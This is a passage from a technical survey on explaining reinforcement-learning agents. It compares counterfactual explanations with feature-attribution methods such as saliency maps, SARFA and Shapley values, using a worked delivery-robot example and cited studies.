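| Without the whole experience | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for most of the agent's preference for braking. Without it, the agent would still have chosen to brake, but by a narrow margin, because leaving the road also ended the episode and so prevented it from earning more reward. An engineer can look up episode 435 and judge whether the lesson was sensible.

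To find out whether these decisions mattered, Irfan and colleagues let a version without the explaining experiences drive up to the explained moment, then handed control to the full version. The full version reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs, while the version without those experiences failed in all 9. In the other six runs, the handover came no more than four steps before the car left the road, too late for either version to recover.

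The 46 out of 47 is less impressive than it looks, because many of the agent's choices were nearly ties. On the full task, the median gap between its two best actions was 0.009, so a single experience could easily change the choice. For 26 decisions, the log also contained ordinary experiences of the foil in the same state, and removing those changed the choice in 6. The foils came from the failing versions, not from people, although the same search would work for a foil that a developer chose. The replay also alters a fixed log, whereas an agent that had never left the road in episode 435 would have explored differently afterwards and might have left it in episode 436.

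### Whether explanations from the current state miss plans and goals

The main argument for all these methods is that the current state can't fully explain an agent's action. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, with risky ice along the way. The reason it moved right could lie in the past (it picked up the blue key), the future (it is heading for the blue lock) or its preferences (it values speed over safety). A list of the features around the agent might include none of these reasons.

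Changing the state can also capture the effect of past experience. A policy chooses an action from the state it receives, so an earlier event can affect the choice only if it has left a trace in that state. If the agent is carrying the blue key, for example, that is a feature of the state, and a search can change it. The same is true of a goal that the agent receives as an input. An explanation misses these features when its designers search only the visible scene, and they can correct that by including the agent's memory and current goal in the search.

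The argument about preferences is stronger. A second robot could make exactly the same choices as the first in every state, even though its designers penalised the delay that people cause instead of the danger of hitting them. All state counterfactuals would be the same for the two robots, and so would rollouts of a foil the user picks, because those rollouts depend only on the policy and the environment. Telling the robots apart requires information about the rewards or the training history. The difference would matter to a manager deciding whether to let staff wave the robot through a crowded corridor.

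A policy of this kind need not contain a plan. The agent's actions may look planned even if it chose each one separately, based on the state at the time. A rollout shows the sequence of actions, but it doesn't show that the agent worked it out in advance.

People nevertheless tend to explain an agent's action by what it makes possible later. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of their behaviour. Most referred to a future action that the current one made possible, such as attacking later with the soldiers being trained. A third of the participants had already read causal explanations of the agents, which may have influenced how they wrote. The paper extends action influence models with a neural network that predicts the later action, so that they can give answers of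 this form. For the StarCraft question, such an answer could include what the extra supply depot would let the agent do next, as well as "one depot instead of three".

### What the methods need

The extra information comes at a price, since every method here needs something besides the finished policy.

| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts of a user's foil | A course of action | A simulator or a learned model of the environment, plus hand-made concepts for answers in words |
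| COViz | One action | A simulator that can reload a saved state |
| Action influence model | One action | A causal graph drawn by hand and a log of what actions did |
| Reward decomposition | One action | A reward divided into meaningful types |
| Altered series of actions | Many small actions | A simulator and a new round of training |
| COUNTERPOL | The policy | A target return, many trial runs and further training |
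| Replay without bad experiences | The training history | A complete training log and an agent that stores its values in a table |

When these needs arise matters as much as their size. A developer can build a simulator after the robot is in service, but can't recover a training log that nobody kept. The reward types are easiest to define before training, when the designers still know what each penalty is for. After training, someone could estimate the separate values by watching the fixed policy collect each type of reward, but would first have to recover the original reward function.

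A manager who buys a finished robot may have none of this. She can still have someone test the policy on an altered state, such as an empty corridor, but she would have to ask the manufacturer why people affect the robot's choices so much.

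## How feature attribution explains an agent's action

Feature attribution usually needs only the finished policy and a way to run it on altered inputs. Its scores always refer to a particular output. For the delivery robot, a convenient output is the gap Q(detour) − Q(short), which was 6.5 that afternoon. A positive score means the feature favoured the detour over the corridor.

To score a feature, a method has to estimate what the output would have been without it. But a policy can't run without a value for every feature, so every method replaces the missing feature with something, and the scores depend on the replacement.

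### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely used method for agents that play from images. It is a perturbation method, meaning that it disturbs part of the input and watches the output. Their agents see each frame of an Atari game as 80 by 80 grey pixels. To score a location, the program blends a blurred copy of the frame into a small area around it, runs the network on the result, and calculates

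S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the partly blurred one, and π gives one number for each action, before the network's final step turns these numbers into probabilities. The program squares the change in each number, adds up the squares and halves the total to get a score. It does this at every fifth pixel in each direction and draws the scores over the frame as a saliency map. A second map shows how much the blur changes the agent's estimate of its future reward.

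Greydanus and colleagues blurred areas of the image instead of covering them with a grey square, because a square adds new colours and edges that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong, a simple tennis game, mainly makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the agent prepared this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that works against one predictable opponent. But a low score for the ball doesn't prove that the agent ignores it. The program blurs only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory of earlier ones, so it may already know the ball's position and speed and lose little when the ball is blurry for one frame.

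The formula also adds up the changes for all actions. If hiding an object raised every action's number by 3, the probabilities would stay the same, but the object would still get a high score.

### Scoring one action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) addressed this second problem with a method called SARFA. In one example, the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Earlier methods highlighted White's queen and a certain black pawn, although neither has anything to do with the trap. Removing the queen makes all White's moves worse by about the same amount, and removing the pawn makes a different bishop move better.

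SARFA combines two quantities. *Specificity* is the drop in the probability of the chosen action â when the program removes a feature, which changes the state from s to s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The program computes these probabilities by applying a softmax to the Q-values. White's queen scores low because removing it changes all the Q-values by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

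*Relevance* depends on the other actions. The program leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the rest, and measures how much their probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. It converts this into K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing changes and approaches 0 as the change grows. The black pawn has a low K. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low whenever either of them is low:

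S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

With only two actions, as at the junction, K is always 1 because there is only one other action. Emptying the corridor lowers the detour's probability from 0.998 to 0.18, which gives the people a score of 0.90. Drying the floor lowers it only to 0.97, so the floor scores 0.05.

Now suppose the robot can also wait, with a Q-value of 4.5. Waiting is much better than entering the corridor when two people are in it, but worse when it is empty. Emptying the corridor therefore reverses the order of the two other actions, so K falls to 0.17 and the score for the people falls to 0.26. This makes SARFA's relevance term better suited to answering "why this move?" than "why not that one?" The people matter because they make the corridor unattractive, but SARFA lowers their score because removing them changes how the corridor compares with waiting.

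Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched their choices better than those of two earlier methods. However, the features that determine Stockfish's move may differ from those that experts consider important. Puri and colleagues also list three limits. SARFA can't score an empty square, although an open line is often the reason for a move. Removing features can create impossible positions, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. SARFA also removes only one feature at a time, so it can miss features that work together.

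### Gradients

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. They are fast because one backward pass through the network covers every feature. However, they need the network's weights and, like a gradient search for counterfactuals, an output that changes smoothly. A user who can only send states to an agent and see its actions can't use them, and they don't work on Stockfish because it is not fully differentiable.

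A gradient also describes a function only near the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, almost all of it while x is still small. At x = 1 the curve is nearly flat, with a gradient of 0.034, so a gradient method would assign x little importance.

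Integrated Gradients, a popular remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline. In the example, this recovers the full 0.993. For the robot, the gap rises by 4 for each person all along the line, so with a baseline of no people, the two people get a score of 2 × 4 = 8.

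The battery is harder to score because the detour's value jumps at 20%. On a line from 10% to 60%, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the battery would score 0 even though it changed the gap by 5. A neural network would normally learn a steep slope instead of a jump, and the method can detect a slope if it samples enough points along the line.

### Shapley values

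Testing one feature at a time can miss features when either one alone is enough to keep the action the same. Suppose the output is the robot's choice itself, with 1 for the detour and 0 for the corridor, and the baseline is no people, a dry floor and a 10% battery. If only the floor or only the battery changes to its baseline value, the robot still takes the detour, so both features score 0. But if they change together, the robot takes the corridor.

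Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by trying every combination. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. With n features in total, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. An equivalent recipe is to start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i switches. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

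The scores always add up to the total difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_n = v(all features) − v(no features)

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that this is one of four conditions that together uniquely determine the formula. The others are that features with identical effects get identical scores, that a feature with no effect in any combination gets 0, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of the scores for each output.

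Three features can switch in six orders. In four of them, the robot's choice changes to the detour when the people feature switches. In one it changes when the floor feature switches, and in one when the battery feature does. The people feature therefore scores 2/3, and the floor and battery features score 1/6 each.

The calculation is simpler for the gap because its formula adds up separate contributions. Each feature therefore changes the gap by the same amount in any order. The table gives the scores for three baselines.

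| Baseline | Gap at baseline | People | Wet floor | Battery | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people, dry floor, 60% battery | −4.5 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| No people, dry floor, 10% battery | −9.5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Three people, dry floor, 60% battery | 7.5 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

In each row, the scores add up to the change from the gap at the baseline to the actual 6.5.

### What the baseline means

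The robot, its state and its decision are the same in all three rows. The battery scores 0 when the baseline robot has the same charge and 5 when the baseline robot's battery is almost flat. The two people in the corridor add 8 in favour of the detour against the first baseline, but 4 in favour of the corridor against a baseline with three people in it.

These scores are all correct, but "the battery contributed 5" is incomplete without a baseline, just as "the town is 5 kilometres away" is incomplete without a starting point. A manager who sees the 5 without the baseline might conclude that something is wrong with the battery, when the score means that a 60% charge made the detour more attractive than a 10% charge would have. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers don't state which baseline they used, or present the resulting scores as the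 only correct ones.

The choice of baseline often goes unnoticed because many gradient programs set it to all zeros by default. For the robot, that would mean an empty, dry corridor and a completely dead battery, so the battery would get its 5. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding that Integrated Gradients can give most features different signs depending on whether the baseline is zero or an average.

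A natural baseline for a "why not" question is one in which the agent takes the foil, because the scores then divide up the difference between a case where the robot entered the corridor and the case where it didn't. The first two rows of the table use such a baseline. In the third row, the robot would take the detour at the baseline too, so the scores account only for its slightly weaker preference for that action there.

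### Shapley values for agents

A program can average over many states instead of using one baseline. In their SVERL framework, Beechey and colleagues treat a feature as "unknown" by averaging the policy's action probabilities over the states the agent visits that match the known features.

In one example, a self-driving car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car's policy uses only the direction. Even so, direction and distance both score 0.25 for the right turn, because on this route either is enough to tell which junction the car has reached. The scores measure how much knowing a feature helps predict the action, so a feature can receive a positive score even if the policy doesn't use it.

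The alternative is to fill in unknown features with values from unrelated states. A feature that the policy ignores then always gets 0, but the program may query the policy about states that can't occur. If the robot's corridor is wet only when cleaners are mopping it, the program would query the policy about wet floors with no cleaners. SVERL's averaging avoids such states, but it credits the floor for indicating that people are there. Beechey and colleagues prefer SVERL's averaging but accept that the choice may depend on the user.

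They also show that a feature's score depends on which of three things it explains: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, or a prediction of the outcome. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign's direction influences the car's behaviour but scores 0 for the outcome. Suppose an agent playing noughts and crosses must block its opponent's line or lose. The opponent's two marks get the highest scores for the outcome, because the agent might not block if it couldn't see them. For the prediction, every square scores 0, because perfect play ends in a draw from every position and so no square helps predict the result.

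Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Beechey and colleagues describe a game of Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the policy's output when some features are unknown and another to predict the Shapley values directly for any state. A final correction makes the scores add up to the correct total. They prove that the results are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible fit. However, the proof covers only states that the agent visits under its policy, and real training may stop short of the best fit. Users may well ask "why not?" in unusual situations, where the networks have had the least training.

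### Checking the scores

Feature attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Researchers have also tested whether the scores reflect the network at all.

A randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a saliency map explains what the network learned, it should then change a great deal. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this test on five perturbation methods and four game-playing agents, with 1,000 states per game. They randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer. Most maps changed considerably, but those from the blur method of Greydanus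 and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomised, although that layer decides the action. This happened because the method sums over all actions. The maps became far more sensitive when the calculation used only the chosen action.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues therefore also ran an insertion test, which starts with the whole frame hidden and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, highest scores first. If the scores are right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The table gives the results for Pac-Man, measured as the action's advantage, which is how much more reward the agent expects from that action than from the state in general. Higher values are better.

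| How the test hides pixels | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Random noise | −0.74 | −0.22 |

SARFA was much better than a random map in the black test and worse than one in the noise test. When Huber and colleagues changed SARFA to use noise, it did well on the noise test but fell to about the level of a random map on the black test. A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive an agent is to one way of hiding parts of the input, so it has the same baseline problem.

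They also found that SARFA was generally best at finding what mattered for the choice of action, while covering patches of the screen worked better for finding what mattered for the value of the state. The other methods regularly highlighted the score display, which indicates how well the game is going but may have little to do with whether to move left or right.

These tests look at one decision at a time, but a small change in one action can ruin a long task or make no difference to it. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests attribution for robots that act on camera images and instructions by rerunning the whole task. It removes the highest-ranked parts of the input, restarts the robot from the same position, and records how much of its success the robot loses. The paper's own method, which also scores inputs by what happens over the whole task, reached 0.810 on this measure. Scores based on the immediate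 change in the action reached 0.670, and random rankings reached 0.278. In the reverse test, where the robot received *only* the highest-ranked parts, the best result was 0.104. The method seems to find inputs the robot needs, but those inputs are rarely enough on their own.

### What people conclude from a map

Even an accurate saliency map leaves the user to work out what the highlighted area means to the agent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that made claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

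Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind, using versions of Atari games in which a researcher can move any object. They changed the state of the game and had it draw a valid new screen, whereas saliency methods paint over pixels in the existing one. They trained one agent for each of two games and made three types of saliency map for each agent.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel in a different place should be highlighted too. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways with the tunnel in it and found that the highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position. It weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved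 it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

The second claim was that the agent used the displayed score to guide its route in Amidar, a maze game in which the maps strongly highlight the score. Atrey and colleagues reset the display from time to time, set it to random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, some much more than others, but the highlighting stayed close to its original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was only 0.04 to 0.27, and was statistically significant for just one of the four changes.

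The third was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it, since nearby enemies seemed to be highlighted more. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and highlighting were weak for all five enemies. For one enemy the correlation was −0.28, in the expected direction, but it was only −0.03 when the researchers moved that enemy nearer or further away.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their results cast doubt on how people interpret the maps more than on the maps themselves. A Breakout agent may respond to a tunnel on one side of the screen but not on the other, and a map that shows this is accurate. But the map shows only that certain pixels affected the output in that state, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that the agent understands tunnels.

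### Attribution over whole runs

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (February 2026) asked whether attribution could explain why agents built on language models fail at long tasks. They began with an ordinary classifier that sorts job adverts into IT and other jobs. When they altered the text slightly, the ranking of the most important words stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.86. For a neural network on the same task, the correlation was 0.61. Stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that the rankings are useful, because a method that gave every advert the same ranking would also be perfectly stable.

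To study agents, Chaduvula and colleagues used 50 airline customer-service tasks, in which a language model looks up, changes and cancels bookings. Another language model read the log of each run and answered six yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the agent had lost track of the situation or used its tools incorrectly. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict success from these answers, then calculated a Shapley value for each one. Keeping to the customer's intent ranked highest, followed by keeping track of the situation and using tools correctly. These scores showed which behaviours tended to accompany success across many runs, but not where a particular run went wrong. The labelled logs were more informative about single runs, because each label named a specific kind of mistake.

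Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in single runs, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The Shapley values explained a small model that predicted success from six answers about the whole run. The values did not cover the agent's own inputs, such as the customer's messages and the results of its searches. No method could have identified the step that went wrong from those six answers, because they contain no information about it. The language model that labelled the runs, by contrast, had read the full logs. The experiment did not test attribution over the agent's inputs at the time of a specific action, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

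## What attribution and counterfactuals say about the same decision

The two kinds of explanation seem to contradict each other at the junction. With an empty, dry corridor and a 60% battery as the baseline, attribution gives the people a score of 8, the wet floor 3 and the battery 0. Yet drying the floor alone would not have changed the robot's route, and a low battery appears in two of the four valid counterfactuals.

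### A difference and a boundary

Both explanations are correct. Attribution divides the difference between the actual gap of 6.5 and the baseline gap of −4.5 among the features. The battery accounts for none of it because its charge is the same in both cases. The wet floor accounts for 3 points, whether or not those points affect the robot's choice.

The robot changes its route when the gap crosses zero, so a counterfactual depends on where that happens. A dry floor or a low battery alone leaves the gap above zero, but together they bring it below.

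If the detour were worth 1.5 instead of 5.5, the gap would be 2.5, and drying the floor alone would send the robot into the corridor. The attribution scores would still be 8, 3 and 0, because the gap would shrink by the same amount in the actual state and at the baseline.

For this robot, a reader can work out some of the counterfactuals from the scores. Each feature affects the gap separately, so resetting a group of features to their baseline values lowers the gap by the sum of their scores. The robot switches if that sum is more than 6.5. With a 10% battery in the baseline, the scores are 8 for the people, 3 for the floor and 5 for the battery, so the robot switches if the people alone are reset, or if the floor and battery are reset together. The other two counterfactuals leave one person in the corridor, and the scores don't cover them directly because they only compare the actual number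 of people with the baseline number. Adding the scores also fails when features interact, as they usually do in a neural network.

| | Attribution of the gap | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Why is the gap 6.5 here and −4.5 at the baseline? | What change would have led the robot into the corridor? |
| Output | People 8, floor 3, battery 0 | "If the corridor had been empty", or one of three alternatives |
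| Reference point | A baseline that somebody chooses | The actual state, with a distance that somebody chooses |
| Completeness | The scores account for the whole difference | One answer may omit features that matter |
| Uniqueness | One set of Shapley values for each baseline | Often several valid answers |
| Use for action | Ranks features but tests no particular change | Gives a change that works, if anyone can make it |

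### Comparing the fact with the foil

Many attribution programs explain only the output for the chosen action. For the robot, that output is Q(detour), which is 5.5 both in the actual state and at the baseline with a 60% battery, so every feature gets 0. These scores are correct, because neither the people nor the floor affects the detour's value. But they leave out the corridor's low value, which is why the robot chose the detour.

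*Contrastive attribution* explains the difference between the outputs for the fact and the foil, as the scores of 8, 3 and 0 do. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, designed a type of agent for this purpose. The agent first predicts the effects of each action in terms that people understand, such as how much a spacecraft will tilt or use its engines. A second network turns these predictions into a Q-value, so the agent's preferences depend on them. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the program applies Integrated Gradients to the second network, using the predictions for the other action as the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the two actions' Q-values.

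This method uses the foil as the baseline, so nobody has to choose a reference state, but designers have to define the predicted properties and build the agent around them from the start. The scores also apply to expected consequences rather than features of the current state, so the robot's explanation might include a large score for "near misses" but not the fact that two people were in the corridor.

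Finding a suitable foil can be difficult too. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026) used contrastive attribution to study the failures of small language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The fact was the first token that took the model off course, and the foil was a better token. They kept a foil only if the model recovered when they substituted it, which is itself a counterfactual test. They found clean pairs of fact and foil for 40.7% of failures on a mathematics benchmark but only 17% on GAIA2, which tests agents on long tasks. Even with clean pairs, the attribution scores were informative for only some failures.

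Contrastive attribution answers "why not the corridor?" by showing what counted against the corridor and by how much, but it doesn't show how much would have had to change for the agent to choose it. From the 8 for the people, a reader can't tell that removing one person is enough on a dry floor but not on a wet one.

The scores also don't show whether a feature needs to go up or down. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes two applicants with similar scores for the same feature, although one needs to raise it and the other to lower it. The paper's method, CF-SHAP, uses a set of counterfactuals as the baseline and averages the scores over them. It also shows whether each feature is higher or lower, on average, in the counterfactuals. The table applies CF-SHAP to the robot.

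| Counterfactual used as baseline | People | Wet floor | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One person, dry floor | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Dry floor, low battery | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| One person, low battery | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The battery now ranks above the floor, and the directions are towards fewer people, a drier floor and a lower charge. On three public datasets, Albini and colleagues found that these scores were a better guide to changing a prediction than scores with the usual baselines. But the separate rows show that an empty corridor is enough by itself, which nobody could tell from the averages of 4, 1.5 and 2.5.

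Even with only one counterfactual, we must also choose how to divide the change in output among features that interact. If an output rises from 0 to 1 only when two features change together, an equal split gives each feature 0.5. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also considers the feature values between the original input and the counterfactual, because one feature may start to contribute to the joint effect earlier than the other.

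### When scores are a poor guide to decisions

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining a prediction is a different task from explaining the decision that a system bases on it. In their first example, three features all equal 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The system decides "yes" whenever

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ ≥ 1

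The total is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the highest score but can never affect the decision, because the total is already at least 1 if A₁ or A₂ is present, and A₃ adds nothing if both are absent. The only counterfactual is to remove A₁ and A₂ together.

Explaining the yes-or-no decision instead of the total corrects this, giving A₃ a score of 0. But in another of their examples, A₃ gets 0 even though removing it alone would flip the decision. In two of the six orders in which the features can be added, A₃ turns a "no" into a "yes", and in two others it does the reverse, so the effects cancel out. The 0 here comes from averaging over the orders, not from the baseline as it did for the robot's battery.

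Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar problems with real data from Lending Club, which arranged loans between individuals. They simulated a system that refused credit when the predicted risk of default was above 23%. For one applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change. Each had an attribution score of 0.5, and changing either one was enough to get the loan. When they lowered the risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but each score was still 0.5. Someone who saw only the scores would not know whether to borrow less, earn more or do both.

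The problem is more general than these examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that features with separate effects get separate scores. SHAP, a popular program that estimates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, a user who relies on such scores can't in general predict how the output responds to a change in one feature any better than by random guessing.

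A model with one feature shows why. Completeness forces the feature's score to equal the output at the actual value minus the output at the baseline. Two models can match at both points, and so give the same score, while one rises and the other falls just beyond the actual value. The robot is an exception because its gap rises steadily with the number of people. With three people in the baseline, the number of people scored −4, but a manager who knows that the effect is steady can work out that each extra person adds 4 to the gap. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model on many altered inputs, much as a counterfactual search does.

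Attribution scores can also mislead about the prediction itself. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé describe a model with two yes-or-no features. Its output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first is 0, one version outputs 2 when the second feature is 1 and −2 when it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output. Yet the standard Shapley calculation, which averages over all possible values of the missing features, gives the first a score of 0 and the second 0.5. Marques-Silva and his colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a quantity based on logical explanations.

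Attribution still has an advantage when a decision has many possible explanations. In another version of the Lending Club test, where all twelve features could change, one refused applicant received fifteen counterfactual explanations, which are much harder to take in than a chart with twelve bars. An attribution chart also shows considerations that were not decisive. A manager who learns only that an empty corridor would have worked doesn't find out that the wet floor counted against it. That matters if the manager wants to know what the robot responds to in general, or to compare many decisions.

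Counterfactuals can also depend on a baseline. To simulate removing a feature, Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced it with its average value, which gave one refused applicant six explanations. When they instead used the value expected for similar, successful applicants, the only explanation left was that the applicant's income was too low.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and three colleagues define two measures for comparing attribution and counterfactual methods directly. The *necessity* of a feature's value is how often the decision changes when only that feature is changed. Its *sufficiency* is how often the decision stays the same when that value is kept and everything else is changed. They argue that counterfactual methods look for necessity, whereas attribution methods such as SHAP are closer to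 measuring sufficiency. Each term in the Shapley formula measures how sufficient a feature is in combination with one particular subset of the others, as *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) discusses.

We can count the cases for the robot, because there are at most three people in the corridor and the battery is either low or not.

| Actual value | Necessity: other values that change the decision | Sufficiency: cases with this value that keep the detour |
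|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Wet floor | 0 of 1 | 5 of 8 |
| Battery not low | 0 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

The robot takes the detour in 8 of the 16 states, so each value makes it more likely but none guarantees it. The floor and battery tie on both measures, although the floor's attribution score was 3 and the battery's was 0.

Mothilal and colleagues tested the top three features from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input. They used 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing a single top-ranked feature produced the requested counterfactuals less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time, but this compares seventeen features with one. Higher-ranked features were generally more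 necessary.

Sufficiency was near zero in two datasets and below 20% in the third. These figures look worse than they are because the experiment held a feature fixed and checked whether a search could still find counterfactuals by changing the others. For the robot, a search with two people fixed would find "dry floor, low battery". If the experiment required only one counterfactual, the two-people feature would therefore have a sufficiency of 0, compared with three-quarters in the table.

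They also turned counterfactuals into scores by counting how often each feature changed. For the robot's four counterfactuals, the people would score 3/4 and the floor and battery 1/2 each. How well these scores agreed with LIME and SHAP depended on the data:

- In the Lending Club data, they agreed well, because one feature, the company's own loan grade, dominated the predictions.
- In the German credit data, the correlation between the scores from DiCE, which searches for varied counterfactuals, and those from LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25. It could turn negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. DiCE's top two features in 98% of cases ranked only 13th and 18th with LIME.
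- In hospital data with 222 features, LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation even with each other. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second.

Some of this disagreement arises because DiCE is designed to spread changes over different features. Wachter's method, which is not designed to do this, agreed more closely with LIME and SHAP in the German data. *GradCFA* (2026) also found more agreement, using a method that produces counterfactuals and feature scores together. The method's top feature matched SHAP's in all three datasets, and holding that feature fixed usually made the search for counterfactuals fail. Counterfactuals and attribution seem to agree most when one or two features dominate.

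Agreement also varies when language models explain their own answers. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared attributions and counterfactuals for judgments about whether two records describe the same thing. Agreement was limited for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 but higher for Claude-4.6. Because the models wrote these explanations themselves, disagreement may mean an explanation is wrong.

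In formal logic, the connection is exact. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use two kinds of feature set. An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision. A *contrastive explanation*, in their narrower sense, is a smallest set of features that can change the decision if they take other values. "Smallest" here means that no feature in the set is superfluous. For the robot, the sets are as follows:

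- Abductive: {people, floor} and {people, battery}
- Contrastive: {people} and {floor, battery}

Every guaranteeing set shares at least one feature with every changing set. If two of them had no feature in common, someone could hold the first fixed while changing the second, and the decision would have to both stay the same and change. Each list consists of all the smallest sets that overlap every set in the other list, so a program can derive either list from the other. An explanation of "why the detour?" that lists all the guaranteeing sets therefore also contains information about "why not the corridor?". Attribution scores don't provide this information. For example, the battery scored 0 even though it appears in both lists.

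### Five types of counterfactual

The word "sufficient" has another meaning in work on counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues call an existing value sufficient if it *keeps* the decision the same. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) call a set of new values a sufficient reason if it is enough to *change* the decision. The framework in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) allows logical, probabilistic and causal versions of both necessity and sufficiency.

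Amgoud and Cooper's example is a program that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

A *necessary reason* is a part of the actual situation without which the decision would have been different. When it is mild and the friend likes climbing, the program chooses the mountain. "Mild" is a necessary reason, because hot weather would lead to the beach and freezing weather to the cinema. A *sufficient reason* is what would have had to be true instead for the decision to be different. When it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the program chooses the cinema. "Hot" is a sufficient reason, because hot weather would have led to the beach.

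These two forms divide into five types. Global reasons explain an outcome in general, while the others explain a single case. "Sceptical" reasons guarantee a different decision under stricter conditions than "credulous" ones, which only have to work in the case being explained.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Global necessary | The program never chooses the beach unless it is hot. |
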